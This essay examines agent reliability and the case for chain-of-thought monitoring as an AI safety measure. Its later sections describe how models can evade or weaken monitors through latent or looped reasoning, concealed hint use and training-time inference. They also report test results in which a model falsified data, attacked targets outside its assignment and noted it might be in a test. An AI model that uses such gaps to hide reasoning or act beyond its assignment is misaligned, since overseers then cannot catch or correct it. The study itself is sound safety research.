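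These workplace figures weaken the case for ignoring closed-book failures, because that case relied partly on agents doing well. But the figures don't show that closed-book limits caused the agents' poor results. Agents at work also lack context that their colleagues have, and people ask them for things that no automatic test can score.

### Small errors over many steps

Closed-book failures may matter for agents because every query, action and piece of reasoning an agent produces still comes from forward passes. A weakness in single passes could therefore show up at any step of a long task.

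Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A four-point improvement per step, which would look minor on a benchmark of single questions, more than doubles the agent's success rate.

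But agents can check their work. If the agent notices every error and tries the failed step once more, the step fails only when both attempts fail, so its success rate rises from 0.95 to 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975. Over 20 steps, that gives 95%. If it notices only a share *d* of its errors, each step succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*

and the results for *p* = 0.95 are:

| Errors the agent notices | Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
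|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% | 7% |
| Four in five | 98.8% | 79% | 30% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% | 78% |

An agent that makes mistakes on 5% of steps but catches them all does better than one that makes mistakes on 1% and never checks. The second agent would complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. This may be one reason agents have done so well at programming, where a failed test often reveals a mistake immediately. An agent that confuses two people with the same name may get no such signal.

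The calculation also assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent, given tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts of the same kind would have helped only with the last group.

Closed-book gaps are likely to cause failures that persist across retries. A model whose weights contain no link from Pfeiffer to Cruise probably won't produce Cruise on a second attempt. If half of the 5% of errors are of this kind, then even with perfect checking and unlimited retries, the agent gets each step right 97.5% of the time and completes 20 steps without an error 60% of the time. To do better, it needs another way to find the answer, which search often provides.

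We can estimate how much a closed-book failure should lower a forecast. Let *s* be the share of tasks with a step that no tool covers, and *f* the model's failure rate on such steps. If the agent can't complete a task without that step, its success rate is at most 1 − *sf*. With a failure rate of 70%, the ceiling is 93% if one task in ten has such a step, and 99.3% if one in a hundred does. The manager therefore needs to know both how often the agent will have to rely on its weights and how often it fails when it does.

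### Connections nobody asked for

Search helps least when an agent has to notice that two facts belong together. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, often have unusually viscous blood. He proposed fish oil as a treatment. This is a two-hop chain with blood viscosity as the bridge, and anyone who thought to search a library database for either half would have found it.

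An agent can't ask about every combination of facts. *N* facts form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 500 billion for a million facts, so somebody has to choose which pairs to search for.

In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly every known fact "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery". Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), suggests two reasons. A deployed model's weights are frozen, so it can't learn from its own thoughts, and it does nothing between requests. People keep thinking in the background, and an idea may come to them that has nothing to do with what they were working on. As an illustration of what could fill the gap, Gwern describes a "day-dreaming loop":

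1. A program picks two stored facts or passages at random and puts both into a model's context.
2. The model looks for a connection that isn't obvious.
3. A second prompt has a model score the idea for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the good ideas to the store, where it can pair them with other facts.

The loop only needs to combine items in pairs, because a useful pair becomes a new item that the program can combine with a third. It relies on the assumption that recognising a good idea is easier than having one. Gwern presents the loop as one possible answer and doesn't claim to know how the brain does this.

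The loop would avoid the difficulty of latent chaining, but it would be expensive because nearly all pairs are useless. Gwern guesses that the background thinking might cost up to 20 times as much as the work users request, and calls this a "daydreaming tax" that few users would pay. Trying every pair would cost far more. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, so spending 1,000 tokens on each pair, at a dollar per million tokens, would cost $500 million. For ten million facts, it would cost about $50 billion. A filter that kept only pairs of related facts would cut the cost, but Gwern points out that the valuable connections may be between facts that look unrelated.

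A forum post replying to *LLM Daydreaming* argues that models had already produced some insights, so they can't be fundamentally incapable of insight. It treats the limit as practical, but accepts that a practical limit can matter nearly as much as a fundamental one. The difference matters for forecasting because more money or a better filter might remove a practical limit.

### The discoveries of 2026

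Patel's remark is now out of date. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the rate of discovery since January. The clearest change was in software security. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 up to August 5. METR counts 18 of the 39 as confirmed AI discoveries. In mathematics, AI had helped resolve three questions from well-known lists of open problems, which METR calls weak evidence of acceleration. METR found no clear change in seven measures of progress on algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR says mistakes probably remain.

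Larger mathematical claims followed in the autumn:

| Claimed result | Source of the question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid equations (Navier–Stokes) can break down | Millennium Prize list of 2000 | Proof public; its match with the computer-checked version and the credit are in dispute |
| 722 manuscripts on hundreds of problems | About 4,000 problems given to the model | Public; computer-checked proofs for many |
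| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | Long-standing conjecture | Output public; experts still studying it |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Long-standing conjecture | Output public; experts still studying it |
| Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically | Part of a Millennium Prize problem | Proof withheld |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues then showed that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch is probably not fatal. The same article describes OpenAI's 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof. A committee of five physicists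 is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct, so for now it is weak evidence.

The dispute over credit bears more directly on whether models make connections unprompted. According to The Week's *Proof*, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on Navier–Stokes for months, also with an OpenAI model, and say the company's proof drew on their unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians are right, some of the important ideas may have come from them rather than from the model.

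In every row of the table, people had already written down the question. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI turned its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI then used 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent responding to a single prompt produced nearly every result in the later manuscripts, but OpenAI still supplied the problems.

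The results still bear on Gwern's argument. Nobody told the model which earlier theorems to combine, so a correct proof of a hard conjecture probably contains connections that nobody had asked about. Similarly, Anthropic's prompt essentially asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability in a given program, and the model had to work out where to look. These results show that models can find connections a user hasn't pointed to. But a stated goal makes the search much easier, because the model can discard any pair of facts that doesn't help with the proof or the attack, and it can check whether the result works.

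Without a goal, the model also has to judge which questions are worth asking. In one such task in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models did worst where nobody could specify in advance what would count as a good answer, but two tasks are not much evidence, and poor judgment isn't the same as failing to connect facts.

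No computer can certify a claim about a living cell the way Lean certifies a proof. Somebody has to do the experiment, which may take months. Anyone crediting a model with making the connection would also need a record of what the scientists had told it beforehand. METR notes that peers generally judge a biologist's work on qualitative grounds, and METR's review of discovery rates includes no biological series.

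### Matching the test to the forecast

A forecast of an agent's performance should be based on a test that gives the agent the information, tools and time it will have in use. A closed-book score should count in proportion to how often the agent will have to rely on its weights alone.

| Planned use | Suitable test | Weight for closed-book scores |
|---|---|---|
| Web research with hours to spare | The whole agent, on questions about recent facts | Low |
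| Offline assistant | Closed-book questions, with written steps | High |
| Work on a company's private files | Retrieval from files the model can't have seen in training | Low for recall, higher for choosing what to look up |
| Replies within a fraction of a second | Immediate answers, with the text that will be in the context | High for no-CoT scores |
| Spotting risks or research ideas | Tasks that don't mention the relevant fact | Moderate, alongside tests of the whole agent |

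An offline assistant has no search index to help it work around the reversal curse. But if the developer can store an encyclopedia on the device, the assistant becomes a system with retrieval and should be tested with the encyclopedia.

A test of an agent that will work with private files should use those files or newly written ones. Scores on public questions are weak evidence of how well the model will handle a company's contracts, because it may answer those questions from memory. Asking about the contracts without providing the files would be just as misleading, since the model would fail however well it could read them. Some of the test questions should depend on a document they don't mention, such as an old email about a client's allergy.

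Details of the prompt can greatly affect a model's performance when there is no time for written steps. Filler numbers after the question raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also reports that ten of them lowered its score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14 points. A developer of a voice assistant or a fraud filter should therefore test the exact prompt the product will use. If the product puts the customer's records into the context, a no-CoT test with those records is more informative than a closed-book one.

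The forecaster must also decide how often the system may fail. A 50% horizon is of little use to a hospital, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short. An organisation that needs 99% reliability has to run its own trials. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure, so the organisation needs roughly 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

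## Safety arguments that assume complex reasoning must be written down

A weakness that barely affects an agent's users may still help the people who oversee it. If a model can't work out a complicated plan in its activations, it has to write the plan down, where someone can read it. Chain-of-thought monitoring relies on this. An automated monitor, usually another language model, reads the agent's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious so the developer can block the action or investigate.

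### The argument and its premises

The best-known case for this kind of oversight comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system needs long reasoning to cause serious harm.
2. A model can't do that much reasoning latently.
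3. It must therefore write some of the reasoning down.
4. A reader can recognise harmful reasoning in the text.

If all of this is true, a model that plans serious harm will give itself away.

The claim about latent reasoning is based on the transformer's fixed number of layers, which forces a long enough chain of dependent steps to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues believe that current models have the "externalized reasoning property": on hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can understand what it writes by default.

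They don't claim that this guarantees safety. They think many of the most severe harms probably require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they call this an open question. An agent may also need less reasoning to do damage as people give it more authority. For example, an agent that controls a company's payments could lose a great deal of money with a single wrong command.

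A model that has to write down some of its reasoning may still leave out the part that matters for safety. An agent planning a trip may have to write down dates and prices to keep track of them, but its reason for preferring one hotel may take only a single step, which it can leave unwritten. Similarly, a model could write out every difficult part of a task and leave out its motive.

The argument matters more now than it did in 2025, when Korbak and colleagues wrote that AI systems were unlikely to manage a sophisticated cyberattack even without safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

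### Need and habit

A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to. Korbak and colleagues call these necessity and propensity. Someone who adds 27 and 35 on paper could probably have done it in her head, while someone who multiplies two six-digit numbers probably needs the paper. Taking the paper away would show whether she needs it, and a no-CoT test does the same for a model by having it answer without writing out its reasoning.

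Whether a model writes out its reasoning from habit or from need matters because training can weaken a habit without making the model any more capable. If a developer rewards short chains of thought, the model may learn to skip important steps. It may also write differently if it detects that someone is reading. A need is harder to get around, because the model would have to become able to do more reasoning latently or start writing in a way that readers can't understand.

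Many of the best-known failures of written reasoning concern what models habitually write down. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian magazine, Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Following a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so the models didn't need to write about it. The low rates show that we can't count on models to disclose what influenced them, but they are weak evidence about tasks that a model can't do without writing. They may also exaggerate the problem, since a later study that Exame describes found that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned.

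Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that language models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning (*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*). Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that, for most of the successes of monitoring so far, nobody knows how much was due to models needing to write down their reasoning and how much to their tendency to do so.

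### Why two-hop failures looked like good evidence

Two-hop questions seemed to offer a simple test of whether models need to write out complex reasoning. Working out where Russ's spouse was born takes two lookups, and a plan for serious harm would presumably take many more steps. A model that can't do two lookups without writing them out would almost certainly be unable to make such a plan without writing. Balesni and colleagues give this as the reason for their experiments. The first version of their paper, in 2024, called models' failure to answer two-hop questions without written reasoning the "two-hop curse".

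They became more cautious after they later found that the models that couldn't chain two invented facts could chain an invented fact with one from pre-training, so the failure wasn't a general inability to chain facts. They now suggest that researchers who want confidence in monitoring may need to move beyond multi-hop questions.

One of their reasons is that trivia differs from the reasoning that worries safety researchers. Suppose a model in training looks for a flaw in how its developers score it. Most of the relevant facts may be in its context, where they are easier to combine than facts in its weights. A test that relies on recall could therefore make the model look safer than it is.

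Research on mechanisms has traced much of the failure on two-hop questions to where the model stores facts and how it represents the bridge entity. A model with those problems may still do a lot of other kinds of latent reasoning, such as solving maths problems. This is another reason to doubt the argument from two-hop questions, which assumes that a model that fails at the simplest latent reasoning can't do anything more complex.

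Balesni and colleagues recommend end-to-end tests, in which an agent attempts a realistic task while another model monitors its reasoning. These tests measure what a developer wants to know, but only for the tasks and monitor tested. Simple experiments on invented facts still help explain why a result occurs and judge whether it's likely to carry over.

### What happens between readable points

Success with search shows that the whole system can do more than the model can do latently, but it is not evidence of latent ability. A safety argument based on what a model can't do must therefore be about how much the model can do between one readable point and the next.

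Suppose that Ana asks an agent to plan a weekend trip by train to a town with a ceramics museum, for under €200. (The towns and prices are invented.)

| The agent's action | Intermediate result | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for ceramics museums within three hours by train | Alder and Birch | Search result |
| Searches for the opening hours in Alder | Closed on Sundays | Search result |
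| Saves a note | "Alder, visit on Saturday" | Notes file |
| Searches for a train on Friday evening and one back on Saturday evening | €64 | Query and search result |
| Searches for a room on Friday night | €95 | Query and search result |
| Adds the prices | €159 | Calculator output |

The choice of train depends on the opening hours, which depend on the choice of town, so nobody could plan the trip in one step. But a model that can take only one or two steps latently could plan it without writing any chain of thought, because the queries, results and notes would hold everything it had to remember.

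A monitor reading only the chain of thought might therefore see nothing, while one reading the whole record could reconstruct most of the plan. For instance, the search for a Friday train shows that the agent had already settled on a Saturday visit. Nothing in the record shows why it looked up Alder but not Birch. It may have taken the first town on the list, or it may have had a reason Ana would want to know.

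We can calculate how few intermediate records such a task requires. If the task has *n* steps that each depend on the one before, and the model can take at most *k* of them latently, then it needs at least

⌈*n*/*k*⌉ − 1

intermediate records, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a task of 12 steps, a model that can take two steps at a time needs five records, and a model that can take five needs two. A model that can take all 12 needs none. Agents usually leave many more records than this, since every search is an action that others can log. But as latent ability grows, so does the share of the work that an agent could do without leaving a trace.

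Training also treats the chain of thought differently from other records, such as messages and tool calls. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company tries to reward the outcome of the reasoning without grading the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good. Developers can't leave messages and tool calls ungraded in the same way, because these affect other people and systems. Pachocki writes that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, many of which need supervision. So a log of Ana's trip is good evidence of what the agent did, but a friendly message explaining the choice of town is weaker evidence of why the agent chose it.

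### Inferences that a model makes in training

The argument for monitoring also assumes that the model does its reasoning when it answers, but some of it may happen earlier, during training. In out-of-context reasoning, a model infers something from its training documents that none of them states, then uses it without having those documents in its context.

In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on nothing but distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code name. Afterwards the model could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, with no examples in the prompt and no written chain of thought. A person could solve the same puzzle by drawing circles on a map. One distance puts the city somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third determines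 which point is correct.

Training can combine scattered distances even though it can't reverse a single sentence. A plausible explanation is that treating the code name as Paris helps the model predict every distance in the data, so training rewards it. Nothing in "Alice's husband is Bob" rewards the model for producing "Alice" when it reads about Bob.

Treutlein and colleagues worried that a developer might remove dangerous facts from the training data and the model might still work them out from hints in the remaining documents. They found that models trained on individual coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased, but that the ability was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complicated patterns.

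Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues extended the idea to a model's own behaviour in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices that never mentioned risk-seeking, and the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning* (2025) suggests that many such results involve less reasoning than the name implies, because in many of the published cases fine-tuning had in effect added one constant vector to the model's activations, which pushed every answer towards the same concept.

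A model's ability to reach conclusions during training matters for monitoring, even if the process is simple. The model can later use such a conclusion as a starting point, as it would any other fact, and a reader of the chain of thought will never see how the model reached it. The published examples are far from long, secret plans, but they do involve conclusions that leave the model with less reasoning to write down.

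### Monitoring models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models have no readable chain of thought and use a latent one instead. After reading the question, such a model feeds the vector from its final layer back in as the next input several times before it writes an answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) examines how much less effective a monitor is without readable reasoning.

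They gave small models, based on a Llama model with one billion weights, questions with and without a hint that revealed the correct answer. The monitor had to detect when the hint had changed the answer. Since some of the models ignored hints, the researchers first trained all of them to use hints. Before that training, and without hints, the models scored as follows:

| How the model reasons | Maths problems | Common-sense questions |
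|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Written chain of thought | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Latent chain of thought (CODI) | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Latent chain of thought (SIM-CoT) | 56.1% | 64.4% |

The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations as it gives its answer. It worked with every kind of model, including those that wrote no steps. A monitor that read the written steps could match the probe on maths, where a model that had copied the hint often wrote calculations that didn't lead to its answer. Written steps were less useful for monitoring on the common-sense questions, where many explanations can support the same answer. Another reason may be that the models didn't need written steps for those questions and did slightly worse with them, as the table shows.

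Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. That is encouraging for a developer that can train probes on its own model, but less so for an outside auditor who sees only text. The probes also learned from many labelled examples of models using hints, and nobody has a comparable collection of real attempts at serious harm.

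Looped transformers still write a chain of thought, but they can do more between tokens. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether extra loops make that text less informative. They also used hints, with a score that allows for questions the model could have answered anyway. If *a*₁ is the model's accuracy with the hint and *a*₀ its accuracy without, then at least a share

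*R* = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / *a*₁

of its correct answers with the hint must be due to the hint. The score is the share of those answers that the monitor flags, divided by *R*, with a maximum of 100%. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 80% with the hint, so that *R* is 75%. If the monitor flags 45% of the correct answers, the score is 60%.

The researchers ran a small looped model called Ouro, which normally uses four loops, with up to eight. On three of eight tasks, the score fell when they also instructed the model to conceal its use of the hint. These are the results for the version with 1.4 billion weights:

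| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Neither changes in accuracy nor shorter chains of thought explained the pattern. Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which loops twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When the models weren't told to conceal the hint, Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 81.4%, while the ordinary models averaged between 67.2% and 76.9%. The models differ in their training data and in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that looping helps, but it counts against the idea that any looped model must be hard to monitor.

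Both studies mostly test whether models habitually mention the hint in their written reasoning. The hint contains the answer, so a model of any architecture has no need to write about it. To find out whether looping reduces the need for written reasoning, researchers would have to start with tasks that a model can solve only with a chain of thought, then increase the number of loops and see how many of those tasks it can solve without one.

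### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argued that if a model can't control what its reasoning looks like when asked to, it probably can't disguise its reasoning either. Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had more of this control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was harder to monitor. Most of the concerning evidence comes from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, but Astra was also harder to monitor in ordinary tests.

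OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning it more often behaves as its developers intend. When OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation with both models, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In a simulated research task run by the testing organisation Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts and Sol in 36 of 100.

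Other results were less reassuring. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated security exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Apollo found that Astra often wrote that it might be in a test, and doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as strong evidence either way.

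To check whether Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had written down such a suspicion. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. But the check misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down, so it becomes less reliable as monitorability falls.

OpenAI says it won't accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The pledge doesn't specify the limit. Pachocki says that OpenAI will unilaterally hold off on further scaling if necessary, and that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

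Later work also suggests that models will become harder to monitor. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted Pachocki as expecting monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". In November, he and a team at OpenAI gave a more detailed account in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026). They found that no-CoT ability improves as a model gets better at predicting text in pre-training, and with some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that support monitoring were also weakening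 in the institute's pre-release tests of models.

The evidence is also mixed on whether a reader can recognise harmful reasoning. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors given only the actions. But Exame describes a simulation by the UK institute in which one OpenAI model monitored another and missed more violations when it was given the full reasoning as well as the actions. OpenAI hasn't explained why or said how many cases the comparison covered. A convincing explanation in the reasoning may sometimes lead a monitor to miss a violation.

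### How much latent reasoning would be enough

Defenders of monitoring can reply that Astra's latent reasoning, though much better than Sol's, is still limited to short tasks. Its no-CoT time horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, while a plan for serious harm might take an expert days or weeks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, and infers that the danger lies largely in tasks the model can do without a chain of thought. If so, the core of Korbak and colleagues' argument still holds for the hardest tasks.

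A safety argument needs the model to fail almost always, not just half the time. On the fitted curve that puts Astra's horizon at 18.7 minutes, its success rate doesn't fall to 10% until tasks take about 16 hours. The curve is a guess at that length, but it shows that the model may sometimes succeed at tasks much longer than its horizon. Even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, although some of the failed attempts might attract attention.

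Developers can measure each model's limit on unwritten reasoning instead of assuming one. One approach is to calculate how much hidden computation the model's design allows. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns an idea from Google DeepMind into a specific measure of this, and Redwood wants companies to disclose such information about their architectures. Calculating depth doesn't require getting the model's best performance on a test. But depth is only a rough guide to ability, since better pre-training also improves reasoning without a chain of thought.

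The more direct approach is to give the model dangerous tasks or tasks of similar difficulty, forbid written steps, and see whether it fails. As with the invented couples, a failure may come from how the researchers set up the test. A developer that wants to rely on a model's inability should therefore try hard to make it succeed, with different prompts and some extra training. If the model can use more loops than it does by default, the developer should also test it with more loops.

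The result applies only to the model the developer tested. Korbak and colleagues recommend that companies repeat such evaluations, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a company could release an earlier version of the model.
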